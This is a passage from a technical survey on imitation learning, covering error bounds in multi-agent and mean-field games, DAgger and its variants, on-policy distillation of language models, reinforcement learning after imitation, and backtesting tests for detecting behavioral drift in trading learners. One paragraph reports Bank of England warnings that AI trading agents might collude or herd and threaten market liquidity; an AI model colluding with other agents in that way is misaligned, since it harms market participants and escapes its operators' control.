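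*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that the Nash gap can grow in proportion to the horizon even when learners match the experts' occupancy measure exactly. The proof adapts a 2024 example and, like the price war, relies on states the experts never visit. If the experts visit every state, an exact match recovers the equilibrium.

A small imitation error doesn't guarantee a small incentive to deviate. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game in which the experts reach one state so late that it carries almost no weight in the imitation error. One player makes a mistake in that state, which turns the other player's penalty there into a reward. The other player's best policy then differs from the expert's at every decision, even when the imitation error is arbitrarily small.

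The guarantee holds again if each expert's policy is the best one whatever the other players do. With n players and an effective horizon of T decisions, the Nash gap is then at most 2nεT², where ε is the largest imitation error of any player. A player's error is the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 2. With rewards between −1 and 1, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound for two players is 40, out of a possible 200. For ten players the bound is 200, so it no longer excludes any possible gap.

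Bergerault and colleagues extend the bound to other games by adding a term for how far one player's best policy can shift when the other players change theirs slightly. In the price example, that shift is large because a seller's best policy depends on whether its rival would retaliate.

### Imitating a whole population

With thousands of traders, modeling the population as a whole is easier than modeling each pair of traders. A mean-field game treats the population as so large that no individual affects it, but each member's rewards and next state depend on how the population is distributed. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) studies games in which random shocks also hit everyone at once, as a market crash would. It extends a 2023 analysis that did not include such shocks.

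One imitator among experts is fairly safe. Let δ be its imitation error at the worst time step, measured in the situations experts encounter. Over T decisions with rewards of at most r, its average total reward differs from an expert's by at most rT²δ. This bound grows with the square of T, as does the one Ross and Bagnell found.

When everyone imitates, the crowd itself changes, and the bound on what one member could gain by deviating contains the factor

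(1 + L + M)^T

where L measures how strongly the crowd affects what happens to a member and M how strongly the policies react to the crowd. If L + M = 0.1, the factor is 6.7 for 20 decisions and about 22 billion for 250. Like the quadratic bound, this is an upper limit, and it doesn't show that real errors grow so fast. It does mean that a small δ offers no useful assurance over a long run once the imitators replace the experts.

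Comparing the two populations' occupancy measures instead of their decisions gives a bound that grows only with T². But measuring that difference requires a whole population of imitators to act together, so the measurement already includes the feedback that makes the other bound grow so quickly. Both bounds also assume that the environment and the policies change smoothly with the population. A rule that sells everything at a fixed price can violate this assumption.

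In three simulated environments, Lambrecht and Laurière found that learners given only their own state failed to capture how the expert population behaved. Learners that also saw the population's distribution did better. For a trader, the equivalent would be knowing how many others hold the same position, which can't be read directly from a price record.

### How predictable are fund managers?

Funds run by imitators would need a model that can predict what managers do. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) tested whether a model could do this for 1,706 actively managed US stock funds, using data from 1990 to 2023. For each fund, they trained a neural network on 20 quarters and tested it on the next eight. Its inputs were the fund's past holdings, the money flowing in and out, the characteristics of its stocks, interest rates and what similar funds had been doing. The network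 predicted whether the manager would buy, sell or hold each stock. A change of less than 1% in the number of shares counted as a hold.

The network was right 71% of the time on average, compared with 52% for always guessing the manager's most common action in the training period. The accuracy figure covers only stocks that the fund had held throughout the preceding eight quarters, so it leaves out first purchases.

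In *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, Reuter (2025) called predicting the direction of trades a necessary but incomplete step toward predicting their size and timing. He also relayed a question from ChatGPT about how much of the accuracy comes from quarters without trading. Guessing the same action every time is only 52% accurate, so it can't explain all of the network's 71%. But much of the network's advantage may come from recognizing which holdings a manager will leave unchanged.

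Stocks for which the network mispredicted managers' decisions returned 7.98% a year, compared with 7.07% for those it predicted correctly. The least predictable fifth of funds beat similar funds by 0.36% over the following four quarters, while the most predictable fifth trailed by 0.42%. In an email quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Cohen described the unpredicted trades as the source of managers' genuine outperformance. Reuter was not yet convinced that these trades reflect greater effort. He suggested that investor flows or a gradual change in a fund's style could also explain the link between predictability and returns.

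The network's accuracy can't show what a fund under its control would earn or how large its worst losses would be, because the network started each prediction from the fund's real holdings, chose no amounts and moved no prices. The returns also belong to stocks in the human managers' portfolios, and an imitator that wrongly predicted a purchase might still have held the stock. The study therefore doesn't support multiplying the extra 0.91 percentage points by the 29% of decisions an imitator gets wrong to estimate an overall loss of about 0.26 points a year.

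The study suggests more about crowding. According to Advisor Perspectives, the network seems to have learned the industry's common reactions to flows, market trends and other funds. Imitators that learned these reactions but not each manager's peculiarities would trade more alike than the managers do. They would also use one another's trades as inputs, because the network's data include the activity of similar funds. Cohen and colleagues compared each network with its own fund, so they did not test whether a market of such imitators would herd.

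### Official warnings and observed cases

Correlated trading can move markets without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026) describes hedge funds that borrow heavily and pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Market intelligence suggests that these funds contributed to a rise in French bond yields when they cut their borrowing, although the effects on other markets were limited. The Bank attributes this to borrowing and similar strategies, so the episode shows that crowding matters but is not evidence about AI traders.

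Officials have mostly described AI herding as something that could happen. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, but he named herding as a potential risk (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026, the Bank was running simulations focused on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they all respond in the same way to similar prompts (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026). In November, Hall added that trading agents might collude and threaten liquidity, the ease with which others can buy and sell (Jakubowski, *Bank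 of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

The current use of AI agents makes these warnings less urgent for now. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Among financial firms that answered in full, 80% used AI agents to support decisions under human control, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. These figures count firms and cover all their activities, so they don't measure how much trading the agents do or how alike the agents are. The committee considers the use of such agents in systemically important functions limited, but warns that harm could arise even if every system works as intended. In St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026), the traders interviewed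 expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep people in the job for some time.

The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which simulates markets with AI agents as portfolio managers. Such a simulation can show whether particular agents herd under controlled conditions. Its relevance to real markets will depend on how realistically the other simulated traders and prices respond. The same difficulty limited the market-maker study by Hirano and colleagues.

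## Which training methods bring whole runs closer to the expert's?

Behavior cloning doesn't train a learner on the situations that its own mistakes lead to. The oldest remedy is to let the learner act during training and ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues developed this idea into DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in 2011, and many later methods build on it or look for alternatives to it.

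### DAgger step by step

Training starts with an empty collection of examples and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current learner for T decisions. In the first round the expert usually acts instead, so the first learner is an ordinary behavior clone.
2. Record every situation that came up, with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. Add these examples to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new learner on the whole collection.

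After N rounds, the trainer keeps the learner that did best in validation. Early learners can be so poor that they mostly visit situations a better learner would never see. The trainer may therefore let the expert make some of the decisions in step 1, and fewer each round. The expert labels every situation, whoever made the decision.

The guarantee starts from the earlier bound uTε′ on the learner's extra cost, where ε′ is its error rate in its own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert then takes over. If one mistake sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T. DAgger is a way of making ε′ small. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, with unlimited runs in each, at least one of the learners satisfies

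J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε* + a constant

Here ε* is the error rate of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight, over the situations from all N rounds.

The proof treats training as a repeated game. In each round the trainer commits to a policy and then finds out its loss in the situations that this policy reaches. Regret is the average loss over the rounds minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. A no-regret method makes this difference shrink toward zero as the rounds go on. Retraining on everything collected so far has this property if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. It follows that

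lowest loss of any learner ≤ average loss of the learners ≤ ε* + regret

The first inequality holds because the best learner's loss can't exceed the average loss. Each loss in that average is a learner's loss in the situations it encounters, so at least one learner has an ε′ close to ε*.

If no available policy can fit the expert in all those situations, ε* stays high and the guarantee is weak. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also stresses that the bounds rest on assumptions and don't guarantee performance with finite data. For example, a neural network's loss generally isn't bowl-shaped, as the bounds assume. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds the theorem requires grows with u²T², which is about 1.6 million for u = 5 and T = 250, ignoring constants.

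The guarantee covers any cost function that depends only on the current state and action. It therefore covers how often the learner holds a position, which can be measured with a cost of 1 for each day in the position. It covers a cost for holding a position for a twenty-first consecutive day only if the state includes how long the position has been held.

In the original DAgger experiments, twenty rounds were more than enough. In one experiment, the learner steered a kart around a video-game track floating in space, with a human player as the expert. Each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 examples. The behavior clone kept falling off the track however many of the expert's laps it trained on, because most laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from its mistakes. The DAgger learner almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

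In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The clone often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger learners got unstuck. On stages roughly 4,250 long, they covered an average distance of 3,030 when the expert's share of the decisions halved each round, and 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional expert moves help by freeing a stuck Mario, who would otherwise fill the training data with copies of one situation.

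### What corrections can and cannot repair

In the in-or-out example, suppose the learner trained on one year of the expert's recordings, with about 25 days in the position, and estimated the chance of leaving as 0.09 instead of 0.18. Acting on its own for a year, it spends about 45 days in the position. In DAgger, the expert labels each of those days "stay" or "leave", choosing "leave" 18% of the time. Training on both years lowers the typical error of the estimate from 0.077 to 0.046, while a second year of the expert's recordings would lower it to 0.054. DAgger does a little better because a learner that stays in too long gathers more examples of the decision it gets wrong.

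The gain is larger in situations missing from the expert's recordings. Suppose the expert always exits a position on its tenth day, and the learner knows how long it has held the position but misses this exit one time in twenty. The recordings contain no eleventh day to learn from, so one spell in twenty could last for the rest of the run. DAgger collects the eleventh days that the learner reaches, and the expert labels them "leave". If the learner then misses the eleventh-day exit one time in twenty as well, only one spell in 400 lasts longer than eleven days.

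Corrections can't make up for information that the learner doesn't receive. The stop-loss expert described earlier stops trading for the year once its losses reach $30, but its imitator can't see the running total. Under DAgger, the imitator keeps trading past the limit and the expert labels those days "stop", but the imitator can't distinguish them from other days. At least 94% of the labels on every date are still "trade", so a learner that takes the most likely action will keep trading no matter how many rounds it trains for. Zeng and colleagues' robots kept repeating their alignment movements despite corrections for the same reason.

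Querying an expert that knows more than the learner can still help. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) compared DAgger with ordinary imitation on equal budgets of 4,000 simulated episodes. DAgger lowered average cost meaningfully mainly when the expert had full information, because learning from that expert required a wide variety of states. The gains were marginal with two other experts. Lower average cost doesn't show that the learner behaved as the expert would have with its extra knowledge.

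When the expert is a person, labeling every state takes a lot of work, and taking turns with the learner is awkward. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching makes the system oscillate, so people struggle to give useful corrections. In the variant HG-DAgger, the person takes over when the system enters an unsafe state and hands control back afterwards. Another variant, ThriftyDAgger, prompts the person to help only in unfamiliar or risky states. Such methods suit sudden dangers better than slow changes in behavior. For example, a learner that holds a position twice as long as the expert may look safe every day, so nobody would step in.

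### Is it worth asking the expert?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved the log-loss guarantee described earlier, which removes much of the advantage that theorists long assumed interaction has in long runs. For a deterministic expert that the learner can represent, the guarantee limits the lost reward to about R log|Π|/n, where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| the number of policies and n the number of recorded runs. The corresponding bound for DAgger is about uT log|Π|/n. If each decision is worth up to 1, R can equal T, and DAgger's bound is then better only when u is well below 1.

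They also prove that no interactive method can beat cloning across all such problems, even if every mistake is easy to repair. Interaction doesn't help when informative situations come up by chance, regardless of what the learner does. For example, if a crash warning appears at random in one run in a thousand, a hundred runs will probably contain none, whether the learner or the expert is in control.

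According to Foster and colleagues, DAgger can still help if the learner needs a separate rule for every step. It can also help if the expert's first move is very complicated but any error in it is easy to repair at the next step, because the learner can learn the repair instead of copying the move. Foster and colleagues expected interaction to be useful in practice, but for reasons specific to each problem.

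Foster and colleagues counted whole runs, but in a reply, *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) count single labels. Their method, STAGGER, runs the learner, asks the expert about one randomly chosen state and updates the learner immediately, without waiting for labels on a full run. If one label counts as much as C recorded decisions, STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u, which is 50 when R = 250 and u = 5. The proof requires an expert whose choices don't involve chance. In simulated robot tasks with 1,000 decisions per run, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier ones.

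Another reply, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), considers experts who slip. It assumes that each of the expert's actions has probability η of being random noise, and that the learner should perform as well as the expert would without the noise. If η is 2%, only 0.98²⁵⁰ = 0.6% of 250-decision runs are free of slips, so the number of recordings that cloning needs grows exponentially with the length of the run. With interaction, the number grows no faster than the square of the length, because the learner controls the run and the expert only labels actions. A slip then spoils one label but doesn't push the run off course. As in chess, dropping the expert's slips can improve the learner's performance but makes it a less faithful imitation.

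Interaction also helps when the learner is much smaller than the expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the expert's value function, which gives the expected total reward from taking an action and then following the expert. This function can be much simpler than the expert's policy. For example, if two routes are equally good, a learner that only needs to do well can ignore how the expert chooses between them.

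OVI has the expert label states from the learner's own runs. It then looks for the value function under which the expert's choices beat the learner's by the widest margin, and shifts the learner toward actions with high value under that function. The number of labels it needs depends on the number of possible value functions, not the number of possible policies. The paper that introduces OVI proves that no method limited to recordings can achieve this in general.

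In four simulated control tasks, the expert was a network with two layers of 64 neurons each. Cloning and DAgger did well with learners of the same size but got worse as the learners shrank, while OVI still did well with two neurons per layer. But a high reward did not require behaving like the expert. In a separate constructed task, OVI's reward approached the expert's much faster than DAgger's did, yet OVI's runs stayed the same distance from the expert's while DAgger's moved closer.

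### Matching chosen statistics

OVI belongs to a family of methods called moment matching, for which Viano and colleagues credit a 2021 framework by Swamy and others. A moment here is an average over runs, such as the share of days in a position. The designer chooses a set of functions f of the state and action, and training tries to minimize

the largest gap, over all f in the set, between the learner's average total of f and the expert's

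This is a game between two players. One searches a set of functions for the one on which the learner and expert differ most, and the other changes the learner's policy to reduce that difference. If the true reward is in the set, keeping the largest difference small guarantees that the learner loses little reward relative to the expert, even if nobody knows which function is the true reward.

Statistics outside the set can still differ from the expert's. All four rules below hold the position on 10% of days. Under the fourth rule, eight of every nine spells last three days and the ninth lasts 26.

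| Rule | Entries per 250 days | Mean spell | Spells over 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: enters with probability 0.02, leaves with 0.18 | 4.5 | 5.6 days | 1.9% |
| Enters with probability 0.01, leaves with 0.09 | 2.3 | 11.1 days | 15.2% |
| Enters with probability 0.10, leaves with 0.90 | 22.5 | 1.1 days | Almost none |
| Enters with probability 0.02, holds for 3 or 26 days | 4.5 | 5.6 days | 11.1% |

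A method that matches only the share of days could learn any of these rules. Matching the number of entries as well excludes the second and third rules but not the last, which has the same frequency and mean spell length as the expert but nearly six times the proportion of long spells. A designer who cares about long spells has to include them as a target. RAIL similarly targets expected shortfall, and RS-KT targets the whole return distribution.

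The reward alone may also not be enough to learn from. Viano and colleagues construct tasks only two decisions long in which the learner knows the reward exactly, yet the number of rounds any method needs grows in proportion to the number of states, even with the expert's help. The learner can tell from the reward which states are good, but not which actions lead to them.

### A teacher that scores the student's own text

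For language models, the usual way to train on the learner's own runs is on-policy distillation. A small student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model computes the probability that it would have written each token. Training then makes the student less likely to write tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. According to *ResOPD* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the method is now a standard step at leading developers, including Thinking Machines, GLM and DeepSeek.

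DAgger trains the learner on the action the expert would have chosen, while on-policy distillation grades the one the student did choose. With p for the student's probability of a token and q for the teacher's, the quantity to minimize at each position is

Σ p log(p/q)

This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. Cloning the teacher's text instead minimizes Σ q log(q/p), where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. Both are zero for a perfect copy, but they penalize errors on rare actions differently. If the teacher takes an action 5% of the time and the student never does, the reverse divergence is only 0.051 nats, while the cloning loss is infinite. If the student takes the action 15% of the time, the reverse divergence is higher, at 0.070 nats. A student too small to copy everything may therefore drop rare actions, including ones that protect against bad outcomes.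 It also gets little feedback on actions it rarely takes.

Rare tokens also cause a practical problem, because a vocabulary can contain 250,000 tokens and sending all the teacher's probabilities at every position is impractical. Systems usually send only the teacher's few most likely tokens and the score of the token the student wrote. Training on the most likely tokens alone biases the result, while training on the written token alone is unbiased but very noisy. Yang and colleagues group the remaining tokens into one category with a known total probability, and make a finer correction only when the student writes a token from that category. This cut the noise in the training signal by 52–75% compared with using only the written token. When they distilled the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 into a 4-billion-parameter version, their method had the highest average score on four mathematics tests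 among the methods compared, 4.4 points above the closest earlier method using the same teacher information.

Sriraman and colleagues also tested distillation from noisy teachers. One task was adding 31 numbers modulo 7 with a teacher whose choices were corrupted with probability 0.2, and another was school mathematics with a teacher sampling at a temperature of 4. Their variant separates how the student acts from the probabilities it is learning. For example, the student can always take its most likely token. The variant clearly beat both cloning and standard on-policy distillation when the teacher was noisy, and did about as well as they did when the teacher was reliable.

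If a weak student's first attempts at a long task all fail, the teacher ends up grading hopeless situations. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, therefore returned to the original idea of letting the teacher make some of the decisions. They trained students with 4 and 8 billion parameters to repair software over many turns. In each turn either the student or a 30-billion-parameter teacher acted, with the teacher acting less often over time. The student trained on what the teacher would have done.

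The students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, 3.9 and 3.6 points more than with on-policy distillation. On 100 tasks held out from the training source, the gains were one task and three tasks. Unlike distillation, this method needs only the teacher's actions, so it works even when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable. The scores count only solved tasks, so a student could match its teacher's score while taking more turns or failing in worse ways.

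### Adding noise and acting in chunks

For robots and other systems with continuous actions, some training methods can stop errors from growing without repeatedly questioning the expert. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two such methods that practitioners already used. The paper argues that repeated questions are unnecessary in its setting, where the expert is deterministic, needs no memory and can recover from small disturbances.

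Action chunking means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out before looking again. If the system is stable by itself, small deviations shrink while the learner isn't reacting to them. As a simplified example, suppose a deviation is multiplied by 1.05 at each step where the learner looks and reacts, and by 0.8 at each step where it doesn't look. A learner that looks at every step multiplies the deviation by about 200,000 over 250 steps. One that looks at every fourth step multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.8³ = 0.54 per chunk, so the deviation shrinks. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks prevent exponential growth in stable systems. This benefit is separate from chunking's role as a substitute for memory, which Zeng and colleagues found.

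Chunks also delay reactions. A trader who committed to five days of decisions at a time could not sell if a crash began on the second day. Chunks could therefore lead to larger losses in the worst runs, even though they make ordinary runs steadier.

If the system is unstable, chunking isn't enough and the demonstrations have to change too. Noise injection randomly disturbs the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so the data include recoveries from small errors. In a simulated running task, enough noise improved the learner about as much as DAgger-like methods did. With a simulated humanoid, noise injection was more reliable than DAgger, whose early learners performed too poorly to reach useful situations.

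The in-or-out expert could use the same method. If random noise doubles its chance of entering from 0.02 to 0.04, it spends 0.04/0.22 = 18.2% of days in the position, the same share as the flawed learner. A year of recordings then contains about 45 decisions on whether to leave instead of 25, without running the learner. But the data must record what the expert intended each day, or the learner will copy the noise and enter twice as often. With real money, the extra positions must also be affordable.

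### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and adjusts its policy according to the rewards, can improve results after imitation but also move the learner further from its expert. *AllocFlow* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from trading. Every hour, its network chose positions in 20 cryptocurrency futures, with bets on both rising and falling prices. It first imitated a teacher strategy built from automatically discovered trading signals, then trained further by reinforcement learning. The test covered 14 months after the training data ended and deducted trading fees.

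| | Annual return | Maximum drawdown | Return divided by drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 33.9% | 19.6% | 1.73 |
| After imitation | 27.8% | 29.1% | 0.96 |
| After reinforcement learning | 51.4% | 12.8% | 4.04 |

Imitation alone lowered the return by about a fifth and deepened the maximum drawdown by about half. The training loss compared the network's portfolio with the teacher's one hour at a time. Wang and colleagues note that this doesn't force the network to match how smoothly the teacher's positions change or how much the teacher trades. But a maximum drawdown is a single episode, so one test period provides little evidence about the risk of extreme losses.

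Even so, imitation supplied a starting point that reinforcement learning could not find by itself. When training started from random settings, the network lost 75% a year. Its candidate portfolios were so arbitrary that differences in their rewards were mostly noise. Starting from the imitated policy gave the network sensible directions and sizes to vary. The network proposed eight portfolios for each market situation, and the program scored each by its average return over the next 24 hours divided by the variability of that return. Training then favored the portfolios with better scores, with a penalty to discourage large departures from the imitated policy.

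Imitation followed by reinforcement learning worked even without a good teacher. A network that imitated a simple trend-following rule lost money at first, but after reinforcement learning its return was 1.86 times its drawdown.

The final policy beat its teacher on return and drawdown but didn't imitate it more closely. Its daily turnover rose from 1.14 to 1.98 times the size of the account. In two episodes that the researchers picked out, it reversed its position about 11 hours before the price turned, while the teacher and the imitator kept theirs. Over a further six months without retraining, it had an annualized return of 62.5% and a drawdown of 12.8%. All these tests assume that its trades don't move prices.

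After this second stage, the learner's risk depended heavily on the reward. Training on cumulative return gave a higher annual return of 60.6% but a drawdown of 16.8%. Subtracting fees from the original reward reduced turnover to 1.30 but raised the drawdown to 26.0%, deeper than the teacher's. The main network did not receive its current holdings as an input. In a single run that added them, turnover fell to 1.38 and the drawdown was 11.9%.

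## Which tests can show that a learner's behavior or risk has changed?

After reinforcement learning, the cryptocurrency network had a smaller maximum drawdown than its teacher, but one 14-month test can't show whether the network is safer or was lucky.

An evaluator can adapt the tests that statisticians have designed since the 1990s for banks' risk models. These tests compare a model's forecasts of how much a bank could lose with what the bank then lost. The evaluator would use the expert's runs in place of the forecasts and the learner's runs in place of the losses.

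Combining the tests to check an imitator is a proposal, not an established method, but it has precedents in banking. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) describes a joint test of how often large losses happen and whether they cluster. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standard for bank capital, requires a trading desk to pass two kinds of test before the bank may use its own model for that desk.

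### Deciding in advance what counts as a change

The proposed check has five steps:

1. Before running the learner, choose at least one statistic each for frequency, persistence and tail exposure, and set a tolerance for each.
2. Start the expert and the learner from the same conditions and let each act alone for whole runs.
3. Calculate every statistic once per run, then compare the two sets of runs.
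4. Report the three kinds of statistic separately, each with a confidence interval.
5. Pass the learner only if every interval lies entirely inside its tolerance. If an interval lies entirely outside, the behavior has changed. If it straddles the edge, collect more runs.

The tolerances depend on how much harm a difference would do. A firm that set its reserves for a position held on 10% of days might accept a learner that holds it on up to 13%. It has to set this limit before testing, because an evaluator who tries enough statistics will find one that differs by chance. Across twenty independent tests at the 5% level, a perfect copy has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

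A single combined score would let one change hide another. In the in-or-out example, the learner enters the position slightly less often than the expert but stays twice as long, so a score that averaged entry rate and holding time could look normal.

Testing both policies from the same starting conditions rules out different conditions as the cause of any gap. If the expert is a program, the evaluator can also give both policies the same random draws. A perfect copy would then always match the expert, so any gap would come from the learner. However, matching doesn't always make the estimate more precise. In the robot trials at double speed, Learner A succeeded from 11 of the 16 starting positions where the expert failed, but from only 42 of the 84 where the expert succeeded. The matched comparison was therefore slightly less precise than one with separate starting positions would have been.

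An evaluator who treats each run as one observation doesn't have to model how the days within it depend on one another. The evaluator can then shuffle the labels "expert" and "learner" among the runs thousands of times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a gap at least as large as the real one. This test requires independent runs, which can come from a simulator but not from a single trader's history.

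Step 5 is stricter than the usual practice of passing a model unless a test finds something wrong. Under that practice, collecting very little data is the easiest way to pass. Lopez simulated 250 days of trading a thousand times, with volatility that changed from day to day, and tested several risk models at the 5% level. A model that assumed constant volatility failed the standard frequency test only 52.3% of the time, and one that based its forecasts on the past 500 days of returns failed it 23.2% of the time.

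### Counting extreme events

The frequency test that Lopez used comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. A bank's model states a value at risk, the loss that the bank should exceed on a share p of days. If losses exceed it on x of n days, the test statistic is

LR = 2 × [x log((x/n)/p) + (n − x) log((1 − x/n)/(1 − p))]

This is twice the logarithm of how many times more likely the data are under the observed rate x/n than under the model's rate p. It is zero when the two rates are equal. If the model is right and the days are independent, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

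To adapt the test, let n be the number of the learner's runs, x the number with an extreme loss, and p the expert's probability of such a loss. Suppose the expert has one in 2% of runs, and the learner has 10 in 250 runs, where a perfect copy would average 5. Then

LR = 2 × [10 log(0.04/0.02) + 240 log(0.96/0.98)] = 3.97

which only just counts as a difference. In a sample of this size, the learner has to have about twice the expected number of bad runs before the test notices.

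Bank supervisors use a simpler test under the Basel standard, counting the days out of 250 on which a bank's loss exceeds its value at risk. This should happen on 1% of days. Up to four such exceptions put the bank's model in a green zone, five to nine in an amber zone and ten or more in a red zone. The same thresholds could be applied to 250 independent runs of a learner, counting the runs with an event that the expert meets 1% of the time. A perfect copy of the expert would fall outside the green zone 11% of the time, and a learner with double the expert's rate would be in the green zone 44% of the time.

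### Why the position example takes years

Kupiec's formula assumes independent observations, so it works for runs but can be very inaccurate for days. Someone who holds a position today will probably hold it tomorrow, so a year of daily records contains much less information than 250 independent observations.

In the in-or-out example, the expert's holdings k days apart have a correlation of 0.8ᵏ. The variance of the share of days held, over n days, is approximately

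f(1 − f)/n × [1 + 2(0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …)] = f(1 − f)/n × 9

where f is the long-run share, 10%. The powers of 0.8 add up to 4, so the bracket equals 9 and 250 days are worth about 28 independent ones. A perfect copy has the same variance, which gives a standard error of √(9 × 0.09/250), or 5.7 percentage points.

The learner's long-run share is 18.2%, 8.2 points above the expert's. The table shows how strong the evidence looks with and without the correction.

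| | Treating days as independent | Allowing for correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error after 250 days | 1.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Gap after 250 days, in standard errors | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Days until the gap reaches three standard errors | 121 | about 1,090 |

An evaluator who treated the days as independent would report overwhelming evidence of a difference after one year. That conclusion would be correct in this case, but the same test would also wrongly report a difference for about half of all perfect copies, because their share over one year differs from 10% by more than the test's threshold of 3.7 percentage points.

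Even with 1,090 days of data, more than four trading years, the flawed learner would still pass a correct 5% test about three times in ten, because its longer spells make its share vary more than the expert's. If the expert's 10% is also an estimate from an equally long record, each record needs to cover about 2,180 days.

Showing that a good learner has not changed takes even longer. Suppose the tolerance is 7% to 13%. After one year, a perfect copy's 95% interval extends about 11 points either side of its estimate, much wider than the tolerance. Narrowing it to 3 points either side takes about 3,460 days, and even then the copy would pass only if its estimate were exactly 10%. For an 80% chance of passing, it needs about 9,500 days, or 38 years. A simulator can produce that many days in minutes, but a live trial of a few months can only reveal a large change in the time spent in a position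 and can't rule out a moderate one.

### Clustering and the length of spells

Frequency tests such as Kupiec's count large losses, or exceptions, without regard to their order. Twelve exceptions spread over a year give the same Kupiec statistic as twelve in a row, though the second pattern is much more dangerous. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) therefore sorts tests of risk models by whether they check the number of exceptions, their independence or both.

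The standard test of independence comes from Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*. It asks whether an exception is more likely on the day after another exception. Let state 1 be a day with the event and state 0 a day without it, and let n(i,j) count the days in state i that a day in state j follows. Then

LR = 2 × Σ n(i,j) log(r(i,j)/r(j))

where the sum covers the four combinations of i and j. Here r(i,j) is the share of days in state i with a day in state j next, and r(j) is the overall share of days in state j. If yesterday makes no difference, r(i,j) is close to r(j) and the statistic is small. As before, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time when the days are independent. Adding it to Kupiec's statistic gives the joint test, whose 5% limit is 5.99.

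For a bank, clustering is a fault, because it means the model reacts too slowly when markets become dangerous. An expert's decisions may cluster for good reasons. If state 1 is a day in the position, a typical year of the in-or-out expert scores about 95 on Christoffersen's test, and a perfect copy would fail just as badly. To test a learner, the evaluator has to replace independence with the expert's own pattern:

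LR = 2 × Σ n(i,j) log(r(i,j)/e(i,j))

where e(i,j) is the expert's probability of moving from state i to state j, such as 0.18 for leaving the position. This version checks the chances of entering and leaving at once, so its 5% limit is 5.99.

In the in-or-out example, the learner's lower probability of leaving adds about 2.9 to this statistic every 250 days. The addition reaches 9, which is evidence as strong as three standard errors, after about 760 days. A test of the share of days needs about 1,090 days to reach the same strength. It is slower because the share of days also depends on how many times the learner happened to enter, which adds noise and gives no information about leaving, the decision that differs.

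The adapted test counts only moves from one day to the next. One of the rules in the discussion of moment matching enters with probability 0.02, like the expert, but then holds for 3 days in eight spells out of nine and for 26 days in the other. Averaged over all its days in the position, its chance of leaving is 0.18, the same as the expert's. The test therefore could not distinguish this rule from the expert with any amount of data.

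Comparing the full distributions of spell lengths reveals the change quickly. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Here that gap is at three days, when 89% of the learner's spells have ended but only 45% of the expert's. For n spells and a known expert distribution, the 5% limit is about 1.36/√n, so ten spells, or a little over two years, are usually enough. A test that only counts how many spells last more than 20 days would need about 18 spells, because most spells are short under both rules. But long spells are what a risk manager fears, so it makes sense to report both tests.

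### The size of the worst losses

In *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Szekely (2014) proposed three tests for checking forecasts of expected shortfall against losses. Many people had thought this was impossible because a 2011 proof showed that expected shortfall is not elicitable, which means that no scoring rule makes the true value the best forecast on average. Acerbi and Szekely argued that elicitability matters for ranking rival models on the same data, not for testing a single model.

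In the adapted form, let VaR and ES be the expert's value at risk and expected shortfall for the worst fraction α of runs. Call each of the learner's runs with a loss above VaR an exceedance. The first two statistics are

Z₁ = 1 − (average loss in the exceedances) / ES

Z₂ = 1 − (total loss in the exceedances) / (n α ES)

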